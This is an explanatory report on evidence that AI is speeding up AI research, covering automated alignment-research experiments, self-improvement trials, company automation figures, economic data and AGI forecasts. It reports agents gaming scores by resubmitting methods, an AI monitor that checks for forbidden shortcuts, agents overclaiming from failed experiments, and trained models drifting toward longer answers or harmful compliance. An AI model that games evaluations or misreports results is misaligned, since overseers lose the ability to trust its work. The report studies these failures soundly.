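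The second model's code runs 17 times as fast as the first's, but it saves only three more days. Making it a further 100 times as fast would save less than five hours. This is the 1/(1 − a) limit again, with a equal to one-tenth.

The gain could be larger if researchers used the faster code to run more experiments on the same chips, especially if a shortage of computing power had been holding them back. It could be smaller if the extra results piled up at the next stage. Anthropic says this has happened with its own code, where Claude now writes so much that human review has become a bottleneck.

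### Automated research on alignment failures

AI agents can also develop new training methods when they have a good way to score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellowship program.

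For each kind of behaviour, the experiment had five steps:

1. Four AI agents surveyed earlier research.
2. Five others, working in parallel, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
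5. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent posted the score where the others could see it.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. A method had to improve the model's results on every benchmark to score well, because leaving even one unchanged reduced the overall score to zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

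The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

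The contest favored the agents, which learned from each result and tried again, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing how those ideas performed. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could search for promising methods that people then refine.

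Another result from the study is harder to explain by luck. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. Both sets did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's suggestion about where to begin made no measurable difference once people had defined the problem and how to score it.

Chen and colleagues found cheating by their AI agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt, but they acknowledge that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

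### Open-ended questions and peer review

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no ready-made score. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

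Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, a separate budget for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

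Problems began when those ideas failed. In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of resuming the search, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. One of the original authors called this a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses while the agents were still working. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own software. That agent found a real dataset but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

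Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was imminent. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Developers have released stronger models since.

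An AI-written paper had passed peer review the year before. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that develops an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at another major AI conference, ICLR. Reviewers accepted one, with a score of 6.33, and rejected the other two. The developers withdrew the accepted paper, as they had agreed in advance.

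This shows that an AI system can write a paper good enough for some reviewers, but an acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably it does good research. Workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and peer review depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI papers are also cheap to produce, so a company could submit dozens and announce only the successes, though Sakana's developers disclosed all three results.

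### Measurable tasks and research judgement

These experiments got different results partly because they compared AI with different human work. Chen and colleagues used ideas that people had developed in a day and couldn't revise, while Kirgis and colleagues used work good enough for a top conference, which had taken specialists months. But this can't explain why the agents in the second study completed all the engineering and still failed to answer the questions.

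Anthropic's best result also came from a problem with a clear score. Its agents studied whether a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant that the strong model performed only as well as the weak one, and 100 percent meant that it performed as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models in Anthropic's products.

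Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It found 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, then had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared these suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model higher than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

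These were moments when people had chosen badly. At 127 other points, where the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Given both figures, AI would beat the researcher more than half the time only if researchers chose badly at over two-thirds of such moments. The test shows that AI's suggestions are improving and could help a researcher who is stuck, but not that AI has better judgement overall.

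How much this weakness matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI that excels at measurable tasks could speed up research a great deal while people still set the direction. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If progress depends mostly on the choice of direction, faster experiments would add much less.

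AI sometimes fails even when the goal is clear. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's tests of finding faults in research code, though experienced people can pass them in hours or days.

AI reviewers might eventually provide a score for open-ended work. In the NeurIPS study, they rejected the agents' drafts often enough that developers might use such reviews to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewers could recognise a good one. If reviewers are unreliable, a faster supply of results could also give a false impression of progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to check, AI could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice.

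### Systems that work on their successors

In none of these tests does a system build a better successor that then builds a better one itself. Even that wouldn't show that the feedback was getting stronger. Researchers would also need to give the original system its successor's task, with the same time and computing power, and check whether the successor did it better.

Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one, but the experiment did not test whether the stronger model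 became better at AI research.

Most of the later experiments also concern post-training, which turns a model that has learned from large amounts of text into a useful assistant. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system for automating post-training, calls it the part of the loop that is open to study. The experiments largely leave out the initial training, which gives a model most of its knowledge.

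*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a larger trial. Ten leading AI models each had six days and 1,000 hours of chip time to train its own copy of a much smaller Nvidia model to work as an assistant. All ten succeeded. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76 percent of the gap between the starting model and Nvidia's own finished version across 12 benchmarks.

The agents then had three more days and a record of which answers users had preferred. Benchmark scores rose only modestly, and the gains had no clear link to what users liked. Some agents encouraged their models to give longer answers, and one model became more willing to help with harmful requests. The agents again found it easier to succeed at a measurable task than to work out what would count as an improvement. The models they trained also could not take over the agents' own work.

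In another experiment, a mid-sized model edited its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers this work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But every session started from the original model, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves.

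*RSI-Env* (2026) comes closer to a loop, because the improved system carries out the next improvement. An agent started at 82 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It rewrote its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, which raised the score to 85 percent. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train a new version of its model, and the score rose to 88 percent.

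This is a sequence of only two improvements on a narrow test, and it doesn't show that the first helped with the second, since the original agent might have written equally good examples. Elsewhere in the study, gains on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on others, and using a stronger model to make the improvements didn't consistently give better results.

A longer run would be better evidence if the gains came from more than luck or extra computing power. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets out conditions for such a test. A single run has to produce several improvements, researchers have to evaluate every version on the same budget, and the gains have to carry over to new tasks. The improved agents also compete against a strong human-developed research agent.

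According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, a system called AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and produced seven successively better versions of a research agent. These versions also did better on tasks they hadn't seen before, but there was no evidence that the later ones were better at producing the next improvement. A search can find seven improvements in a row without getting better at searching, so the result fits steady progress as well as the start of a takeoff.

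## Records from AI companies and the wider economy

Controlled experiments show what AI can do with a research task, but not how much it speeds up a company with thousands of employees and a vast number of chips. The best evidence of that speedup comes from AI companies' records of their own work. National accounts and business surveys show how much of the effect has reached the rest of the economy.

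### Narrow systems that improved AI production

AI was helping to make better AI well before it could do a programmer's job. For example, Google's AlphaChip program arranges blocks of circuitry on a chip so that the wires between them are short. It places the blocks one at a time, gets a score for the finished layout and learns from the score. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported that it produced layouts in under six hours, a job that took engineers months.

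Google has used AlphaChip to help lay out several generations of the chips that train its AI models. In 2024 the company said that AlphaChip had shortened the wires by about 3 percent in one generation and about 6 percent in a later one. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues (2023) found that older techniques often matched or outperformed Google's method. Google replied that they had skipped the program's initial training and given it too little computing power.

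Even if Google is right, this feedback is weak. Wires that are 6 percent shorter don't make a chip 6 percent faster, and layout is only one stage of a project that takes years. If AlphaChip saves two months of a two-year project, it shortens the project by about 8 percent. The next generation of chips then runs AlphaChip faster, but this saves little time because a run already takes only hours.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on a wider range of problems. It stores a collection of programs, uses Google's Gemini models to generate changes to them, runs each new version through an automatic test and keeps the best. EURISKO stalled partly because small changes to its longer rules usually produced nonsense. A language model can generate changes that make sense, but people still have to supply AlphaEvolve with a test that a computer can score.

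AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7 percent of the company's computing power worldwide. These savings are valuable at Google's scale. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, Gemini was also helping to train its successors faster.

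The first gain also had little room to compound. If a 23 percent speed-up in one calculation saves 1 percent of the training time, that calculation originally took only about 5 percent of the time, which is the most that speeding it up could ever save. AlphaEvolve could move on to other calculations, but even a new 1 percent saving every month would let the same chips do only about 13 percent more training after a year. Researchers have estimated that AI algorithms improve threefold a year, and at that rate a 1 percent gain takes a little over three days.

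### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted figures of 90 percent or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may understate Claude's share, because the company can't trace every line Claude writes and other software produces some of the rest.

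Engineers still direct and review much of this code, so Claude's share of the lines is larger than its share of the work. Claude has also needed less correction over time. Its success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged success.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from AL0 (no involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

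Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the two levels just below full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

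The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is striking, but it partly reflects where the boundaries between levels fall. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when a person stops directing each step and starts supervising the task as a whole, which may save that person a lot of time or only a little. Suppose the 26 percent is a share of working time and AI-led work takes no time. By the 1/(1 − a) limit, research would then be at most 1.35 times as fast, before counting any time AI saves on the work it shares with people. Anthropic also used its own model to make the ratings, which is another reason for caution.

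OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can save researchers a good deal of work, but it can't run a research programme unattended.

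Cunningham and colleagues quote another OpenAI figure from July 2026, a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of research computing power that the company used to run coding models internally. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, so the increase could be from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. Those would imply very different amounts of research done by AI.

According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an internal Anthropic study published on 16 October 2026 found that agents' working hours first exceeded employees' hours in March. By August, the agents employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But agents spent about 80 percent of each session waiting for a person to give instructions, make a decision or approve something. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 percent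 in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

*Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of the same study, points out that agent hours measure running time, not useful output. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week. The company was also growing and reorganising quickly, so the study can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes.

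### How much faster progress has become

If AI is doing this much of the work, AI itself should be improving faster. The estimates of that speed-up range from less than twofold to twelvefold, depending largely on what people measure:

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Informal staff polls on how much faster they worked, October 2026 | up to 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times |
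| Median estimate of own output with AI against none, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Pace of improvement in AI capability, October 2026 | 1.9 times |

Anthropic thinks the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more lines don't necessarily mean more useful software. Some of the code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they don't mean that Claude completed four years of planned research in a month.

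The fourfold estimate comes from 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have had anyway. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR's own survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

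The last row of the table is the most useful for judging takeoff because it concerns the quality of the models. METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to confidential information about training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR used Anthropic's own capability index to estimate that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties widened the range to between 1.3 and 3. METR concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80 percent of it to AI's help with research.

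Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. METR's central estimate is compatible with this. Progress sped up by 90 percent, and AI's 80 percent share of that increase would alone make progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the upper end of the interval, AI would more than double the pace. It will take more than a year to establish whether the speedup is sustained.

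METR's study is the best direct evidence that AI can speed up its own development while people still do essential parts of the research. Diario Popular reports that Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more. In its earlier review, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

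The estimate also gives a rough check on whether the feedback could sustain itself. If feedback has made progress 1.7 times as fast and the pace has settled, then 1/(1 − k) is 1.7 and k is about 0.4. The same calculation across METR's confidence interval gives values from about 0.3 to 0.6, all below the value of 1 at which feedback would sustain itself. These values agree fairly well with the estimates based on staff productivity, but if the feedback has strengthened recently, its full effect won't have appeared yet and k will be higher.

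The 1.9 figure calls for caution for three reasons. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its argument, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in tasks that are harder to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

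Individual releases can also mislead about the pace of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the jump happened because the model was larger than its predecessors, so later models might return to a slower pace. METR's finding about computing power weakens this explanation for the year as a whole, but it doesn't show that every large jump came from AI research assistance.

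### Why the public trend still looks steady

Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, shows no comparable recent acceleration. Its best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before that date. The rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026 is close to that rate.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method but added many private benchmarks, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks the trends most likely differ because Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because programming matters more for starting a feedback loop. His explanation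 would also fit a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves fastest at the skills that help to build it.

The two indexes also track different things. The public trend follows the best score among all companies, so faster progress at one company, such as Anthropic, might affect it only after that company had taken the lead.

A straight line on the ECI already represents very rapid growth in the inputs. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so a gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to effective compute growing tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together those would add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has gained. These inputs can therefore explain the public trend without any extra acceleration from AI, though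 AI may be supplying some of the research effort needed to keep algorithms improving at the same rate.

Timing could also hide an effect. Anthropic's automation index rose mostly between February and August 2026, and a leading model can take three months or more to train, so many of the models released by September would have come largely from research done before AI led a quarter of the work.

The internal records and the public trend can therefore both be accurate. Claude can write most of the code while people spend much of their time checking it, and staff can do several times as much work while experiments still wait for chips. With human labour at a third of research effort, the staff survey implies a 1.6-fold overall gain. METR's estimate, which uses different evidence, implies a similar contribution of 1.7-fold.

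### Growth and investment

None of this has yet produced unusual growth in the whole economy. World output grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025 and US output by a little over 2 percent. At those rates, the world economy would double in about 21 years and the US economy in about 32. US output per hour rose by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, up from an average of about 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, but it also grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 as businesses adopted computers and the internet.

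AI's clearest effect on growth so far has come from spending on data centres and their equipment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4 percent of the economy. He cautioned that without the AI boom, some other economic activity would have been higher, partly because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower.

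Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times. The increase equals about 1 percent of US output. It adds less than that to US growth because some of the data centres are abroad and many of the chips are imported. Chan and colleagues observe that AI companies are investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

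Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody uses it for anything valuable. A boom in AI investment can therefore speed up growth without AI making other industries more productive, but the effect fades once spending stops rising. AI can raise growth for longer only if its users produce more.

### What businesses report

Most businesses have noticed little change from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years (more than 90 percent for employment and 89 percent for output per worker, according to People Matters).

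More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the following three years. Yotzov and colleagues found that employees instead expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

If executives are right that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, it will add less than half a percentage point a year to growth, which is a useful but ordinary effect. But the executives surveyed in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of the increase in AI-led work at Anthropic. They may also know little about what future systems will be able to do. The survey is good evidence that AI had barely affected most firms by then,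 but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI becomes able to do most jobs.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found a similar pattern. Most firms used AI in a limited way, mainly through subscriptions. Executives thought AI had improved productivity by more than their firms' revenue showed, perhaps because new products and better service take time to earn money. Earlier technologies such as computers also took years to appear in productivity figures. But unlike firms in earlier technology waves, the typical firm hadn't much increased its equipment per worker.

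Firms that use AI heavily can gain from it without much effect on employment or measured growth. In November 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers. According to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, they benefited more often from handling more work or improving their service than from cutting costs. Only two said that employees had lost their jobs to automation, but about two-thirds had reduced hiring because of AI. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so their results are likely to be better than most firms'.

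### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Slow growth today wouldn't rule out an approaching growth explosion if the economy were already changing in the ways that models predict would come before one. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such changes in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used "singularity" to mean a point after which growth accelerates sharply because of rapid improvements in computing and AI.

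His tests depend on the elasticity of substitution. If the price of computing halves relative to everything else and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy about 2.8 times as much computing relative to other things, so relative spending on it rises by 41 percent. Computing then keeps becoming more important and pulls overall growth up. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much, so relative spending falls by 29 percent and slower industries hold growth back, as in Baumol's account.

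Nordhaus applied this to what people consume and to what businesses use in production. If computers and other capital can easily replace workers, capital should receive a growing share of income. Businesses should also use more capital for each unit of output, and computing should make up more of that capital. Productivity growth should accelerate. Wage growth should too, even as labour's share of income shrinks, because in his model each remaining worker has ever more capital to work with.

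Most of his tests counted against an approaching singularity. Where the data did move in the right direction, the change was so slow that a singularity would still be about a century away or more. More recent US data give a mixed picture:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent evidence |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | Faster than in 2007–2019, but no faster than in 1995–2004 |
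| Capital's share of income rises | Yes; labour's share of business income was at its lowest since 1947 in late 2025 |
| Firms use more capital for each unit of output | A great deal more at a few AI companies, little more at the typical firm |
| Computing makes up more of investment | Yes, and the increase is rapid |
| Wage growth accelerates | No; hourly pay rose by only about 1 percent after inflation in 2025 |

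The two positive signs are weaker than they look. Labour's share of income in the United States has been falling since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work, and economists have suggested many other causes, including globalisation and the growing power of large firms. Computing's share of investment has risen because a few companies expect AI to become very valuable. This rise would be stronger evidence if other businesses were also replacing workers with AI and producing more as a result.

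These tests could also miss an early takeoff. Nordhaus looked for changes in broad economic statistics, but a feedback loop inside a few AI companies could strengthen for some time before it affected those statistics. The tests are better suited to detecting an economy already close to explosive growth than an acceleration in AI research.

### Revenue and the loop inside AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues say that AI companies are already in a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue buys more chips, and the chips are used to make still better AI. Their model's equations can also describe the whole economy, with GDP in place of a company's revenue.

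Their figures allow a rough estimate of whether the company's loop of revenue and training compute could sustain an acceleration without any faster research. Each extra ECI point would have to raise the company's budget by about 15 percent, the same as the research threshold, because the model assumes that training compute and better algorithms improve AI equally. Leading AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year. That is revenue growth of 7 or 8 percent per point, about half of what is needed. Revenue would have to grow about tenfold a year to reach the threshold.

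The loops also reinforce each other, and in the model their strengths add. If the research loop has a strength of 0.4 and the revenue loop 0.5, the total is 0.9, before counting the extra experiments that revenue pays for. Progress at a company could therefore sustain itself without new outside money, even though neither loop would be strong enough alone.

This is only an illustration. Revenue may have tripled partly because more customers discovered existing models, so the whole increase should not be credited to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that much of the money AI companies spend has come from investors rather than customers. Investors can keep the loop going when revenue falls short, but they can also stop it if they lose confidence. Local opposition is another limit, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months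 of 2026.

For now, the loop can operate without much effect on GDP because AI companies are small compared with the world economy. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue triples its sales, the extra $100 billion is less than 0.1 percent of world output. But after tripling every year for five years, its annual revenue would be about $12 trillion, around a tenth of current world output. Revenue can't keep tripling for that long unless AI takes over a large share of existing spending or makes the whole economy grow much faster.

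## Forecasts of human-level AI and of the growth that follows

Human-level AI can cause a jump in growth this century only if it arrives in time. Most forecasters expect it to, but their dates differ by decades, and far fewer have forecast how fast the economy will grow afterwards.

### Current dates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and reports answers from December 2024. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. The combined answers gave an even chance of reaching it by 2042.

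AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023 to take the survey, and about 10 percent replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less of their work.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for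 superforecasters.

Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join, defines its AI milestones by lists of tests. To count as "weakly general", a single system has to do well on a conversation test, a reading test, school mathematics and an old video game. The harder milestone adds a long adversarial conversation, difficult programming problems and the assembly of a model car. In July 2026, the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the first milestone (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the second (about 1,900).

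The blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI more simply in *My AI Opinions*, as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

| Forecaster | What AI has to be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Pass four fairly easy tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
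| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation | 2098 |

### How much the definitions explain

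The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey. Some researchers answered the question about tasks, and others answered one about when every occupation would become automatable. The second group's date was 56 years later, though it should have been no later than the first group's, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

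Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One possible cause is that respondents are asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, before they are asked about all occupations, which may make them think of specific obstacles. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), so it isn't limited to one sample.

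Changing the wording can therefore move a date by more than 22 years, the gap between the earliest and latest of the other forecasts. But the definitions don't explain the whole spread. The AI Impacts question about tasks is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper. Yet its date is eight years earlier, even though the institute's experts answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. Part of the difference must come from who answered and how each question treats the possibility that AI never arrives.

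The institute's even-chance date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2050 to roughly 40 percent (half of 80), so without the assumption the panel's even-chance date would be later still. AI Impacts instead tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which rules out some possible delays.

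The panel's figures are also predictions about what its members will agree on, which led to a dispute over the institute's first report, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The report said that experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, pointed out that the experts had been asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030, not how likely rapid progress was. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23 percent if they expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute changed the report's wording.

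### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, whose model treats coding and research judgement separately, has revised its dates several times. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, considered 2027 the most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and the scenario was closer to the 80th percentile for speed.

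The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

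The forecast dates then moved earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly in August. A November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists under the title *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, followed METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become almost twice as fast.

The central date moved later and then earlier by several years within 19 months, largely because of changing estimates of how much AI speeds up research while people still do part of it. Small differences in these estimates compound over time, so forecasts based on this feedback will probably keep moving until companies can measure the speedup better.

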